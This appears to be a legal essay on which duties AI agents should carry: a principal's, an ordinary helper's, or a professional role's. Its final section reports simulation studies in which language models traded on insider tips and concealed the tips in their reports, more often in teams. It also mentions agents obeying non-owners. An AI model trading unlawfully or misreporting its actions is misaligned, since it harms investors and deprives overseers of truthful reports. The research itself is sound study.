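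Criminal codes differ on what state of mind makes a helper guilty. The Model Penal Code requires him to have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence, while Washington State requires only that he know his act will do so. Under the first rule, an assistant who helps with a sale he knows is illegal, but only wants to keep his job, might escape conviction. A designer of AI agents shouldn't copy that rule, because an agent that does whatever it is told arguably never has the purpose of making a crime succeed.

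The designer should also keep the mental element for assisting a crime, though O'Keefe and colleagues suggest dropping it for offences such as making false statements. An agent can avoid those offences, but almost anything it does can help a criminal. Without the mental element, an agent that booked a train ticket for a burglar would have assisted a burglary even if it had no way of knowing. Knowledge is the most workable standard for an AI agent, even where the criminal law requires more.

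### Torts, trusts and contracts

Civil law also restrains helpers. Section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers people who act together in committing a tort. As Yao summarises it, people can be liable for carrying out a shared plan, for substantially helping or encouraging someone else to breach a duty, or for contributing substantially to a harmful result while breaching a duty of their own. Someone who helps with another's breach is liable only if he knows it is a breach. An agent is ordinarily liable to outsiders only for breaching his own duties, but this rule in effect gives him a duty not to knowingly help someone else breach theirs.

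Clerical help can be enough to make someone liable for another person's wrong. *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) arose after a burglar, Bernard Welch, killed a doctor who came home during a break-in. Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, was not there, but for years she had typed his letters, kept his accounts and handled payments for the goods he sold. A federal appeals court held her liable for the death because she knew he was involved in some kind of property crime, and violence was a foreseeable result of such crime. Many people now want AI agents to type letters and keep accounts.

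There are limits to a helper's liability, though. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued several internet companies for letting Islamic State use their platforms. The Supreme Court held that the companies had not aided the attack, although they knew that the group was among their users. By analogy, an agent that serves thousands of company directors doesn't become an accomplice just because some of them are bound to be trading illegally; it has to know something about the particular sale it is helping with.

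The rule for trusts is similar. In *Royal Brunei Airlines v Tan* (1995), a travel agency held money from ticket sales on trust for an airline but spent it on its own business, and then became insolvent. The Privy Council, Brunei's final court of appeal in such cases, held that the agency's managing director had to repay the airline himself because he had dishonestly assisted the breach of trust. American courts usually ask whether the helper knowingly took part. So if a trustee tells an independent-helper agent to lend trust money to his own failing restaurant, and the agent has read the clause that forbids such loans, it should refuse, because a helper can't lawfully assist a breach it knows about, even though the duty of loyalty is the trustee's.

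Ordinary contracts are different. An outsider who persuades someone to break a contract may be liable to the other party, but courts generally exempt an employee who acts in good faith for his employer. In the English case *Said v Butt* (1920), a theatre's managing director refused to admit a critic of the theatre who had got a ticket through a friend. The judge said the director would not have been liable for causing the theatre to break a contract even if one had existed. The furniture maker's clerk has the same protection, so an independent-helper agent can send the offer even if it has read the maker's promise to the first shop. That is usually the right result if the maker can afford to compensate the shop.

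### The finance director's order with and without knowledge

Suppose the finance director's agent read the draft results this morning while sorting her mail, so it knows the quarter was bad. It also knows her job from her email signature. She then tells it to sell all her shares today.

A human assistant with the same knowledge would be helping her commit insider trading. Prosecutors could charge him as an accomplice, and the SEC can sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to a breach of the securities laws. The agent therefore refuses, as it would under the extension design, even though here it doesn't have a finance director's duties.

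It's less clear what the agent knows if she only asks it to protect her savings. Suppose it has access to the draft and, out of her twenty investments, chooses to sell all her shares in her own company. O'Keefe and colleagues report that most participants in the Cambridge workshop favoured some form of interpretivism for AI systems, the view that a system has whatever mental states best explain its behaviour. On that view, the odd choice of shares is evidence that the agent knew about the results. If its written reasoning mentions the announcement, that may be better evidence.

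The agent might also learn the facts halfway through. If it opens the draft after selling half the shares, it did nothing wrong by selling them, but it should cancel the remaining orders. Under the Model Penal Code, a helper can end his part in an offence before it happens by making his help wholly ineffective. Cancelling the orders does that for the unsold shares, so the agent doesn't also have to call the police.

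Now suppose the finance director has given the agent access to her brokerage account but not to her mail, and it knows nothing about her job. The imagined assistant sees a customer who wants to sell some shares, and he may sell them, so the agent places the order. The director is as guilty as before, because the law holds a person responsible for what she does through an innocent helper, and the investors who buy the shares lose just as much.

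An agent built on the extension design would probably have sold the shares too, since nothing it had seen suggested that she was an insider. If the agent knows that she is the finance director but hasn't seen the results itself, the only practical difference between the designs is whether it asks if she has seen them. An extension agent has a reason to ask, because the answer determines whether she may sell, though she could answer falsely. An independent-helper agent places the order without asking, because an ordinary assistant has no general duty to question his employer about her investments.

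Sometimes even the assistant would have to stop. If a person strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it, courts treat him as though he knew it. If a message in her mailbox has the subject line "Q3 draft: much worse than feared", the agent can't claim ignorance by leaving it unopened.

### What an innocent helper lets through

An AI agent is easier to keep ignorant than a human assistant. A finance director can do it just by disconnecting one folder, whereas a human assistant overhears conversations, remembers last year's results and notices when his employer seems worried. He may also ask questions because he is afraid of prison, a fear that O'Keefe and colleagues point out AI agents lack. These differences weaken the defence that human assistants are often ignorant too and that the law tolerates it.

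A designer could respond by judging the agent on what it should have known. An agent that can search ten thousand messages in a minute arguably should know whatever is in them. But then it would have to search the finance director's mail before every trade, and the design would lose the advantage of needing few facts about her. A reasonable compromise is to treat the agent as knowing what it has already read, what the task requires it to read and anything it has been avoiding.

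Ignorance matters most for strict-liability duties, which people can breach without knowing anything is wrong. The president of the drug company in *Dotterweich* was guilty although nobody had shown he knew about the bad drugs. An accomplice, however, normally has to know the facts. In the English case *Johnson v Youden* (1950), a builder had sold a house for more than the legal maximum by taking an extra £250 from the buyer. Prosecutors also charged the three partners of the law firm that handled the sale, but the court held that two of them were not guilty because they had known nothing about the extra money. An AI agent that handled the paperwork for such a sale without knowing about the extra money would let it go through.

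The third partner had found out about the £250 but misread the statute and thought the arrangement was legal. The court held that he was guilty, since ignorance of the law was no defence. His case weakens one of the arguments for the independent-helper design. An agent that knows the facts can't plead that it never studied the rules for builders, bank officers or company insiders. Under this design, the agent doesn't have to investigate its principal, but it still has to learn the law that applies to her.

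The design is weakest where the law imposes a duty to act. Under the Model Penal Code, a person with a legal duty to prevent an offence is an accomplice if he makes no proper effort to prevent it, with the purpose of promoting or facilitating it. Pennsylvania's version omits this rule, and an ordinary clerk rarely has such a duty anyway. So if a bank's manager tells an AI agent to close rejected loan applications without writing to the applicants, the agent can probably obey under this design. The applicants could argue that the agent actively helped to conceal the decisions, but a clerk accused of the same thing would have a good chance of defeating that argument.

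This gap is smaller in practice than it sounds, because most banks want to comply with the law and will tell the agent to send the letters, which it will do. The gap matters when the principal has forgotten the duty or doesn't want to perform it. Forgetting is easy to deal with, since even an ordinary helper can ask whether anyone has written to the applicants. But if a manager replies that nobody should write to them, nothing in the agent's design prevents the manager from ignoring the duty.

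### An unlawful act in several harmless parts

A principal who has no helper ignorant of her wrongdoing may be able to divide the task among several AI agents, so that each knows too little to recognise it. Suppose the finance director uses three agents. She asks one, which can read her mail, to rate the company's prospects from one to ten, and it answers "three". She gives the number to a second agent, without explaining what it measures, and asks how much of her shareholding, which she calls "investment A", she should keep. It says none. She then tells a third agent, which can see only her brokerage account, to sell the shares. Only the first agent knows the company's results, and it doesn't know that she plans to trade. A human assistant who did any one of these tasks with the same knowledge would have done nothing unlawful.

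She could do the same with three people, but she would have to hire them and keep them from talking to each other. Splitting the task among AI agents costs almost nothing, and she can delete the conversations afterwards. The independent-helper design is especially vulnerable to this because each agent's duty not to assist depends on what it knows. The extension design helps only if the last agent has a reason to ask about her job.

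Banking law offers two possible answers. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank had failed to report a customer's repeated cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each made by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, even if no single employee knew everything. In 1986 Congress had also made it an offence for anyone to split up a transaction to avoid such a report.

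A developer could pool its agents' knowledge in the same way, treating all the agents working for one person on one task as a single helper. The agent about to sell the shares would then count as knowing what the first agent had read. This would work best where one AI agent plans the job and gives parts of it to others, because the planner already knows the whole task. The planner should refuse to delegate any part that it could not lawfully do itself.

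Pooling what agents know is harder when the finance director divides the work herself, perhaps among agents from different companies. Pooling can also go too far. If her husband's agent knew everything hers had read, it might refuse to make an innocent sale for him and so reveal the bad results. The developer should therefore combine what agents know only when there is good reason to think they are working on the same task for the same person. A determined principal could still avoid pooling by using separate accounts.

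An offence of splitting modelled on the 1986 law would bind everyone, so an independent-helper agent would have to refuse as soon as it realised that the finance director was dividing a task to hide its purpose. But the last of her three agents may never realise this, so the offence would deter her more than it would help the agent.

### Whether duties for agents distract from their developers

A recurring criticism at the Cambridge workshop was that treating AI agents as having legal duties could obscure who is responsible and draw attention away from the companies that build them. If a newspaper reports that "an AI agent broke the law", for example, readers may forget to ask who built it.

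The workshop report also describes a proposal that makes this fear more concrete. Courts would judge the conduct of both the AI system and its developer, and the more reasonably the system behaved, the lower the developer's standard of care would be. Each of the finance director's three agents behaved as a reasonable helper would, given what it knew. The developer would therefore face a lower standard, even though it had decided how little each agent would know and remember.

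O'Keefe and colleagues reply that describing AI agents as actors more accurately captures what developers and users are doing, which is creating and directing a new kind of actor. They think developers and users should have a duty to ensure that their agents follow the law, and they list several forms this duty could take. For example, a developer might have to take reasonable care to build a law-following agent, or anyone who deployed an agent that was not law-following might be strictly liable. The agent's duties would then set the standard the company has to meet, much as a building code sets the standard for a house and we judge the builder by whether the house meets it.

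This is a good reply if legislatures adopt both parts of the proposal. If they gave duties to AI agents but not to developers, the critics would be right, because software has no money to pay damages. Legislators can also deal with the problem directly. According to Yao, a California law known as AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence. A company sued there can still argue that it took care.

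The independent-helper design gives developers a bad incentive to limit what their agents know, because an agent that knows less has fewer reasons to refuse, and customers tend to prefer agents that rarely refuse. A developer could shorten its agents' memories, or keep them from sharing what they have read, and still truthfully claim that the agents never knowingly help anyone break the law. If the law makes developers responsible for building law-following agents, it should cover these design choices as well as what an agent does with the facts it has.

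## Duties that follow the job the AI agent is doing

Under the role-based design, an AI agent's duties depend on the work it does, whereas the extension design gives it its principal's duties and the independent-helper design gives it those of an ordinary assistant. Like a lawyer, an agent doing legal work must keep confidences and be candid with the court, whether its user is a law firm or a tenant who can't afford a lawyer.

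The argument for this design is that it protects people who have to rely on work they can't check. Professional duties protect patients, clients and courts, but when a lay person has software do the work, neither the user nor software acting as an ordinary helper has those duties. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, observe that lay people increasingly use AI this way. People now use it even for jobs they would never have hired a professional to do, such as translations they would otherwise have gone without.

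Kolt and colleagues list role-specific rules among the law's advantages as a guide for AI. Fiduciaries, company directors and officials each have their own rules, so a system that negotiates purchases for consumers should behave differently from one that works inside a government agency. But these two systems have different employers as well as different jobs. An agent that buys office chairs for a city does the same job as one that buys them for a shop, yet only the city has to follow public procurement rules, which an agent that considered only its job would miss.

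### A brief on which the designs disagree

Suppose a landlord is suing a former tenant over a wrecked kitchen. He represents himself, and his AI agent runs the case as a lawyer would, researching the law and drafting a brief for him to sign. To prove what the repairs cost, he tells the agent to quote his builder's price list, which he has promised in writing to keep secret. The agent has also found a decision by the state's highest court that goes against his position. The tenant's lawyer has missed it, and the landlord wants to leave it out of the brief.

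Model Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association (ABA), whose rules most states have adopted in some form, requires a lawyer to tell the court about a binding decision that directly contradicts her client's position if the other side hasn't. The rule governs lawyers, so it doesn't apply to the landlord.

An agent built on the extension design leaves out the price list because the landlord promised to keep it secret, and the decision because he has no duty to mention it. An independent-helper agent follows both instructions, since a clerk has made no promise to the builder and has no special duty of candour to the court. A role-based agent quotes the prices, perhaps after reminding the landlord of his promise, because a client's contracts don't bind his lawyer. But it refuses to prepare the brief without the decision.

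The landlord may feel cheated, since he could lawfully have written the brief himself and left the decision out. But courts depend on lawyers to bring them the relevant law. If thousands of litigants had agents with a lawyer's skill but not a lawyer's candour, judges would decide more cases without knowing the relevant law. This argument is strongest when the tenant has neither a lawyer nor an agent, and weaker when she has a good agent, because it would probably find the decision.

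The agent's duties also depend on how much of the job it does. If it only corrects the landlord's spelling, it is doing a typist's work, which carries no duty of candour.

The design is less useful for the finance director who wants to sell her shares before the bad results come out. Her agent is doing what a broker's customers do for themselves, because there is already a broker at the other end of the app. Customers have no professional code, so the agent would have to rely on the general law, which forbids it to help with the sale if it knows about the results.

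### Supervising a lawyer's helpers

Model Rule 5.3 covers nonlawyers who help lawyers. A lawyer who supervises a nonlawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the nonlawyer's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own professional obligations. When a paralegal tells a reporter about a client's divorce, the authorities can discipline the supervising lawyer if she ordered it, or if she found out in time to limit the damage and did nothing. They can't discipline the paralegal, and the ABA, in its comments on the rule, tells lawyers to take that into account when supervising. In 2012 the ABA changed "assistants" in the rule's title to "assistance" to make clear that the rule also covers outside services.

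The ABA's ethics committee applied the professional conduct rules for lawyers to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Managers of law firms must set clear policies on the use of AI, and supervisors must see that staff follow them. A lawyer needs her client's informed consent before she enters information about the case into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in her engagement letter isn't enough. How closely she must check the output depends on the tool and the task. The opinion places all these duties on lawyers and none on the software.

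Under Rule 5.3, then, an assistant behaves much as the role-based design requires, but only because a lawyer is in charge of him. The landlord isn't a lawyer, so nobody has to make the landlord's agent behave compatibly with a lawyer's duties. The rule is a good model for a law firm setting up its own agent, but it gives a developer little reason to build the same duties into an agent meant for everyone.

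The rule for junior lawyers is a closer precedent. Under Model Rule 5.2, professional duties bind a junior lawyer even when she acts on a senior colleague's orders, though she may follow his reasonable answer to an arguable question about those duties. A role-based agent in a law firm could defer in the same way. If the supervising lawyer reasonably thinks that a later statute has made the awkward decision irrelevant, the agent can leave it out. The landlord's agent has no such colleague, and the landlord's opinion is no substitute, because he isn't answerable to anyone for the profession's standards.

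### Laws written for the helper

US health privacy law gives some outside companies duties of their own. HIPAA, a 1996 federal statute, requires health insurers, hospitals and most doctors to protect patients' information. An outside company that handles this information for them, for example to send out bills, is a "business associate". Such a company originally answered mainly to its client, under their contract, but Congress changed the law in 2009 and regulators can now penalise the company directly. A company becomes a business associate by doing this work, even if nobody has signed the contract that the rules require.

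A business associate's duties differ from the hospital's. The company must keep the records secure, use them only as the contract and the law allow, and tell the hospital about any breach. It doesn't have to give patients the notice explaining their privacy rights, which is the hospital's job. A developer that runs a dentist's AI agent on its own servers would probably be a business associate, with duties that fit its part of the work. An agent built on the extension design would instead start with all the dentist's duties and have to work out which applied to its task.

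HIPAA still makes the helper's duties depend on its client. If a patient uploads her own scan to the same developer's chatbot and asks what it shows, HIPAA generally doesn't apply, because the developer isn't working for a doctor or an insurer. She would be just as upset if the scan leaked. An agent whose duties follow its job would protect the scan equally whether it was working for her or for her doctor, which is more than HIPAA requires.

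Duties under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) depend less on who the client is. A "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. Processors have their own duties to keep data secure, record what they do with it and tell the controller about breaches. The regulation exempts people who use data for purely personal purposes, such as keeping an address book. But under its recitals, which guide its interpretation, it still applies to companies that provide the means for doing so. A company can therefore have duties that its customer lacks, which is an assumption of the role-based design.

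A data processor must normally follow the controller's instructions, but if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law, it must tell the controller immediately. An AI agent could likewise tell its principal whenever it suspects that an instruction conflicts with the duties of its job, and refuse only in clear cases.

The regulation also prevents a company from avoiding a controller's duties by calling itself a processor. A processor that decides what to use the data for counts as a controller for that use. Suppose a shop hires a company to run an AI agent that answers customers' emails, and the company starts using the emails to guess which customers are pregnant. The company then has a controller's duties for the guessing, whatever the contract calls it. A designer could likewise judge an agent's role by what it does, so that the landlord couldn't remove the duty of candour by telling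 an agent that runs his whole case that it is only a typist.

HIPAA and the GDPR place duties on companies, not software. They are good evidence that legislators can write workable duties for a particular kind of work, but the software's designer would still have to decide which of those duties the agent should observe.

### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the company's models to operate within applicable legal constraints, which can vary, for instance, with the country or state that the developer or the user is in. The passage doesn't mention the user's profession or office, or the job that the model is doing for her, so it is compatible with all three designs. In one of the document's examples, a user types "legal insider trading", and the model should explain how insiders may lawfully trade rather than refuse to discuss the subject.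 The example doesn't address what the model should do if the user orders it to sell shares.

Other OpenAI rules keep the models out of the professional's role. The Model Spec has a rule headed "Provide information without giving regulated advice", as listed in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026). OpenAI's *Usage Policies* also forbid customers to use its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This is almost the opposite of the role-based design, because the model avoids a lawyer's duties by not doing a lawyer's work. The policy is sensible for a chatbot but harder to maintain for an agent that researches the law and drafts the brief, since the agent has then done most of the lawyer's work.

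A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models could add the missing duties itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which developers' instructions outrank users'. A company that sold legal help to landlords could tell the model to always cite adverse decisions, and a landlord couldn't cancel the instruction. But a company that didn't give the instruction might attract more landlords.

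SpaceXSI, another AI developer, leaves professional duties with its customers. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* requires customers in regulated industries to comply with those industries' regulations, and states that SpaceXSI is neither a broker-dealer nor a registered investment adviser. The policy tells the principal to observe the principal's duties but does not instruct the model to observe them.

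Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closest to the role-based design. It suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, and then adjust for the ways Claude differs from a human. Anthropic also applies this test to the particular roles Claude takes on, so when Claude helps a journalist, it should check facts as an exemplary journalist would. Anthropic's list of professional standards includes following relevant laws, policies and procedures. The word "relevant" leaves some doubt about whose laws these are, but the test as a whole suggests they are the laws that apply to the job.

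It is a guide to judgement, though, rather than a list of duties. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes the document as favouring good judgement over rigid rules. Yuval Shany, a law professor, likewise finds mostly broad standards in it (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, University of Oxford). It is therefore hard to predict what Claude would do with the landlord's brief. The test's result depends on which professional Claude takes itself to be. An exemplary lawyer would cite the decision, while an exemplary assistant to a man representing himself might explain the risk of leaving it out and let him choose.

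In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which it wants to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This ranking covers what a model should do once it has found a rule that applies, but not whose duties count. The landlord's agent would first need to know whether a lawyer's duty of candour is one of its rules.

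### Loyalty to the user

Fiduciary duties could attach to almost any job that an AI agent does for someone. O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants in the Cambridge workshop overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the conditions that traditionally justify these duties. They took this as a strong initial reason to treat either developers or the AI systems themselves as fiduciaries of their users.

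Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, show what such a duty would add. A user asks an agent to buy something for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450 but chooses the $450 offer because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for and may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

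The extension design doesn't forbid this, because the user wouldn't break any law by paying $450 herself. An independent-helper agent would buy at $425, since a human assistant owes loyalty to the person he works for. A role-based agent would too, because loyalty is part of the job of buying for someone else. Loyalty comes from a relationship, but it isn't one of the principal's own duties, so a designer who copied only those duties would leave it out.

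Making the company the fiduciary would be more useful than making the software one. The company signed the deal with the seller before the user asked for anything, and it has money to compensate her. But a duty on the company alone doesn't specify which offer the agent should choose, so the designer would still have to build loyalty into the agent's behaviour.

Loyalty doesn't protect outsiders. A perfectly loyal agent would want to leave the adverse decision out of the landlord's brief. O'Keefe and colleagues note that some people understand fiduciary duties as including an obligation to obey the law. That obligation would stop a loyal agent from committing fraud for the landlord, but it wouldn't require the agent to cite the decision. Only a lawyer has a legal duty to do that, even though it hurts the client. The lawyer's duty is also more precise than the idea, suggested at the workshop,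 that agents might owe fiduciary duties to the general public. A lawyer must tell the court about the decision, but she doesn't have to weigh the tenant's interests against her client's.

### Jobs without settled standards

Many jobs that AI agents do have no professional code. Nobody licenses people to manage a family's subscriptions or keep a lonely person company. Asscher and Musolesi add that even established professions have no single ethic that all their members accept. Translators, for example, disagree about how to balance fidelity to the original text against the client's needs.

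Disagreements of this kind matter less for legal duties than for ethics. If a restaurant owner wants her agent to soften the insults when it translates her letter to a supplier, some translators would object, but the law generally allows this, so the agent can follow her instructions. A role-based agent needs a standard only where the law imposes one. Where no special rule exists, that standard is usually the duty to take reasonable care.

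It is hard to say what counts as reasonable care in a new job. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study that compared how people and language models judge whether someone was negligent in not taking a precaution. Both gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, although most scholars favour judging by cost and effectiveness. A job that hardly anyone has done before has no common practice to refer to, so this approach is little help there.

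One proposal discussed at the workshop would treat an AI system as unreasonable if it caused injury at a higher rate than the combined rate for humans and AI systems doing the same kind of thing, regardless of what is customary. Suppose human travel agents make a costly mistake in 20 of every 1,000 bookings and AI agents in 5, and AI agents handle 90% of bookings. The combined rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 mistakes per 1,000. An AI agent that made 8 per 1,000 would be unreasonable, although it was much more reliable than a human.

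This standard could help a court or a buyer judge a system with a long record. It is much less useful to an agent deciding on a single booking, because the agent can't work out from an error rate whether to pay a non-refundable deposit without asking. It also doesn't cover duties such as confidentiality, which an agent can breach without causing any injury that a court would count. For a new job, it seems better to start with the general law and loyalty to the user, and to adopt a professional duty only where the reason for it clearly applies. For example, users tell a companion chatbot secrets similar to those they would tell a therapist, so it could adopt a therapist's duty of confidentiality without also having to keep clinical notes.

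### Several jobs at once

A human professional usually has one job at a time, while an AI agent may translate a letter, give medical advice and write code in one afternoon. Asscher and Musolesi compare such an agent to a person who practises both translation and medicine. She follows the ethics of whichever she is doing and, where necessary, subordinates both to more general principles or finds a compromise. This works well for tasks done one after another, because the agent can switch duties when it switches tasks.

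Deciding which duties apply is harder when one act belongs to two jobs. Suppose an agent with medical skills is interpreting between a nurse and a patient, and the nurse reads out a dose ten times too high. An interpreter should pass on what people say without changing it, but nobody giving medical advice should pass on a dangerous dose. The standards of the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, an American professional body, allow an interpreter to speak out to protect someone from serious harm, for instance if the staff have overlooked a life-threatening allergy. The agent can therefore query the dose with the nurse before translating it, so it doesn't have to alter her words.

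General duties usually take priority over those of a role. The translation scholar Andrew Chesterman, whom Asscher and Musolesi quote, holds that any professional ethic "must be subservient to more general or universal ethics". The law mostly follows the same order, since no profession's rules permit fraud, but a role sometimes displaces a general duty. Some American states require every adult to report suspected child abuse but make an exception for what clients tell their lawyers. A doctor's licence doesn't cover her software, and a designer likewise shouldn't assume that the lawyers' exception covers an AI agent just because it is doing legal work.

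Some jobs conflict so badly that the law keeps them apart. An auditor has to report problems in a company's accounts, while the company's lawyer has to keep its secrets and argue its side. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore forbids an accounting firm that audits a listed company from also providing it with legal services. If a listed company asked one AI agent to audit its accounts and to defend it against shareholders who said the accounts were false, the agent should take only one of the jobs.

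Giving the other job to a second copy of the same agent might not be enough. The ban applies to the whole accounting firm, so a partner in another office can't take the legal work either. This is partly because a firm might go easy on a client that pays it for other services, and a developer that sold the company both agents would have the same temptation. The two copies could also overlook the same things, so that the auditor missed the lawyer's mistakes. The company would do better to get its auditor and its lawyer from different developers.

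## How an AI agent can tell which duties apply

When the finance director tells her AI agent to sell her shares, the agent receives only a line of text. It may not know who typed the line, what post she holds or what she read last week. Under any design, the agent has to work out its legal position from what it can see, but some designs require it to establish many more facts than others.

### What each design needs to know

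The extension design requires the agent to have the most information. Before the share sale, the agent must identify the person giving the order, discover that she is finance director of the company whose shares she is selling, know which duties come with that job, and find out that she has seen the bad results. If it misses any of these, the sale goes through.

An agent built on the independent-helper design needs nearly all the same facts to recognise insider trading, but it doesn't have to look for them.

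A role-based agent mainly needs to know what job it is doing, which it can usually tell from its instructions and its own actions. But its principal's status sometimes matters too, such as when the agent is buying office chairs for a city.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent could work out which country's law applies from location data, information about the user or the company deploying the agent, and any contract that specifies the governing law. But location can mislead. If a Munich doctor attending a conference in Chicago writes to a patient back home, an agent that relied on her phone's location would look up the wrong rules on consent.

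### Checking claims about status

People have a reason to claim some kinds of status and to hide others. A man who wants to see a patient's records may falsely say that he is her doctor, while an insider who wants to sell shares has reason to hide her job. An agent should therefore ask for proof when a claim would loosen its limits, but it can usually accept a claim that would tighten them. For example, a user who asks to sell shares gains nothing by falsely saying that she is the finance director.

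It is much easier to prove that someone has a licence than that they don't have a duty. A medical board can confirm that someone is a doctor, but nobody certifies that a person is not an insider or has never signed a confidentiality agreement. Public records help in some cases. Listed companies name their finance directors in their reports, so an agent that knows its user's name could check in seconds whether she is one. Court orders are harder to find because they are scattered among many courts, and private contracts usually aren't in any register.

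Outsiders can also abuse an agent's willingness to accept new duties. A rival of the furniture maker could email the maker's agent a forged court order banning sales of the maker's best chair. The agent should briefly pause those sales and check the case number with the court or the maker's lawyer, because obeying every emailed order without checking would let anyone shut the business down.

Some agents have trouble telling even whom they work for. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents that had email accounts, file systems and lasting memory, and documented failures that included agents obeying people who were not their owners. An agent that takes orders from a stranger may also handle its owner's affairs as if only the stranger's legal duties applied.

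People give up some privacy when they tell an agent about their legal status. A man who wants his agent to respect a no-contact order must let the software, and perhaps its developer, keep a record of the order. He may reasonably worry about who else will see it, since prosecutors in *Heppner* obtained documents that an executive had made with Claude. The agent could store the restriction without the reason, for example as an instruction never to write to a certain address. That reveals less, but it would also stop the agent from sending messages that the order allows, such as one about the children's schooling.

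### Several principals and partial views

Suppose a car insurer deploys an agent to help its staff assess claims, and an employee asks it for everything it can find about a driver. European data protection law places a controller's duties on the insurer, not on the employee who typed the request. The agent should treat the insurer as its principal, because the employee is doing the insurer's work. If it treated the employee as its principal, it would miss most of those duties. But if the employee uses the same agent to write to his landlord, he is the principal for that letter.

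The agent can often tell the developer, the deploying company and the user apart because they give their instructions through different channels. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, argues in an issue brief that the developer and the deploying company should both owe users loyalty. The agent would not be able to work out from that loyalty which data protection duties to observe, because those duties protect the driver.

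Facts also get lost when one agent hands work to another. An agent that manages the finance director's affairs may know her job but tell a trading agent only to "sell 40,000 shares at $25 or more". A principal can split a task this way on purpose to withhold facts, but ordinary summarising has the same effect. The managing agent could pass on a restriction with the order, such as "no sales of this company's shares before the 14th without the legal department's approval", so that the trading agent can comply without knowing the reason. This works only if the managing agent foresees which restrictions matter and the trading agent, which may belong to another company, follows them.

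### Identifiers and registered entities

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a homeowner who lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one authorised the connection.

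Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks for the law. "Thin identification" ties each AI action to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick identification" separates AI agents from one another as lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. They propose to do both with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate identifying the A-corp, and without one the action would not legally be the A-corp's. The A-corp's managing agent could give narrower permissions to the agents below it.

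The certificate would do much to show who the principal is. A trading agent could trace an order to an A-corp and its owner, and a stranger without the certificate couldn't give valid orders. Simpler identifiers for AI systems, which Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, could also link an agent to a person. Neither system would show that the owner is a finance director or that she has read the results. An A-corp might make her status harder to see. If it held the shares, the seller would be a company that holds no post, so an extension agent would have to look past it to the owner. Thick identification mostly helps courts and regulators after something has gone wrong, and does little for an agent trying to learn its principal's duties.

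An identifier could be extended to carry proof of status. A medical board, for instance, could digitally sign a statement that the identifier's holder has a current licence, without disclosing anything else about her. That would deal with false claims to be a doctor. A common format could also carry restrictions from one company's agent to another's. The National Law Review reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started an initiative on standards for secure agents that can work together, which would be a natural place to develop such a format. But an insider who wants to sell would have no reason to present a credential that would block the sale, so an agent could still learn of some statuses only from public records or its own files.

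### Insider trading in simulations

An agent that has all the facts may still not act on them. The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4 played an investment manager. Shkolnikov (2026) recounts in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that GPT-4 received an insider tip, traded on it and then left the tip out of its report to a fictional manager. Nobody had told it to lie. Shkolnikov concludes that the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 had a deceptive aim of its own, because the experimenters supplied the role and the goal, and some randomness in how the model chose its words affected the result. His point about the model's motives is fair, but a designer who wants to prevent unlawful trades still needs to know how often they happen.

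In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario with seven open-weight models, four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure. They ran each combination 100 times with a single agent and 100 times with a team of three, for 14,000 runs of each kind. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs and teams in 68.2%. In about nine out of ten of those runs, the agent's report concealed or misrepresented the tip's role.

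The ban here rests partly on status, because the tip was secret information that someone had leaked. The prompt gave the agent its role, its firm's business and the tip, so it didn't have to discover any of them. All three designs would forbid the trade. The firm may not trade on such a tip, an assistant may not knowingly help it do so, and a professional portfolio manager may not trade on the tip either. The results therefore show how often these models disregard a duty that every design would give them, but provide no reason to prefer one design.

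Experiments by Onyame and colleagues weaken the hope that sharing information between agents is enough. In the main team setting, one agent gathered the facts, another recommended a strategy and a third decided, and each could read what the earlier ones had written. Under "existential pressure", with instructions that stressed ethics, single agents traded on inside information in 10% of runs and teams in 91%. A lack of shared information can't explain that difference. Training helped more. After training on general examples of honesty, none about insider trading, teams traded in 37% of runs overall instead of 68%.

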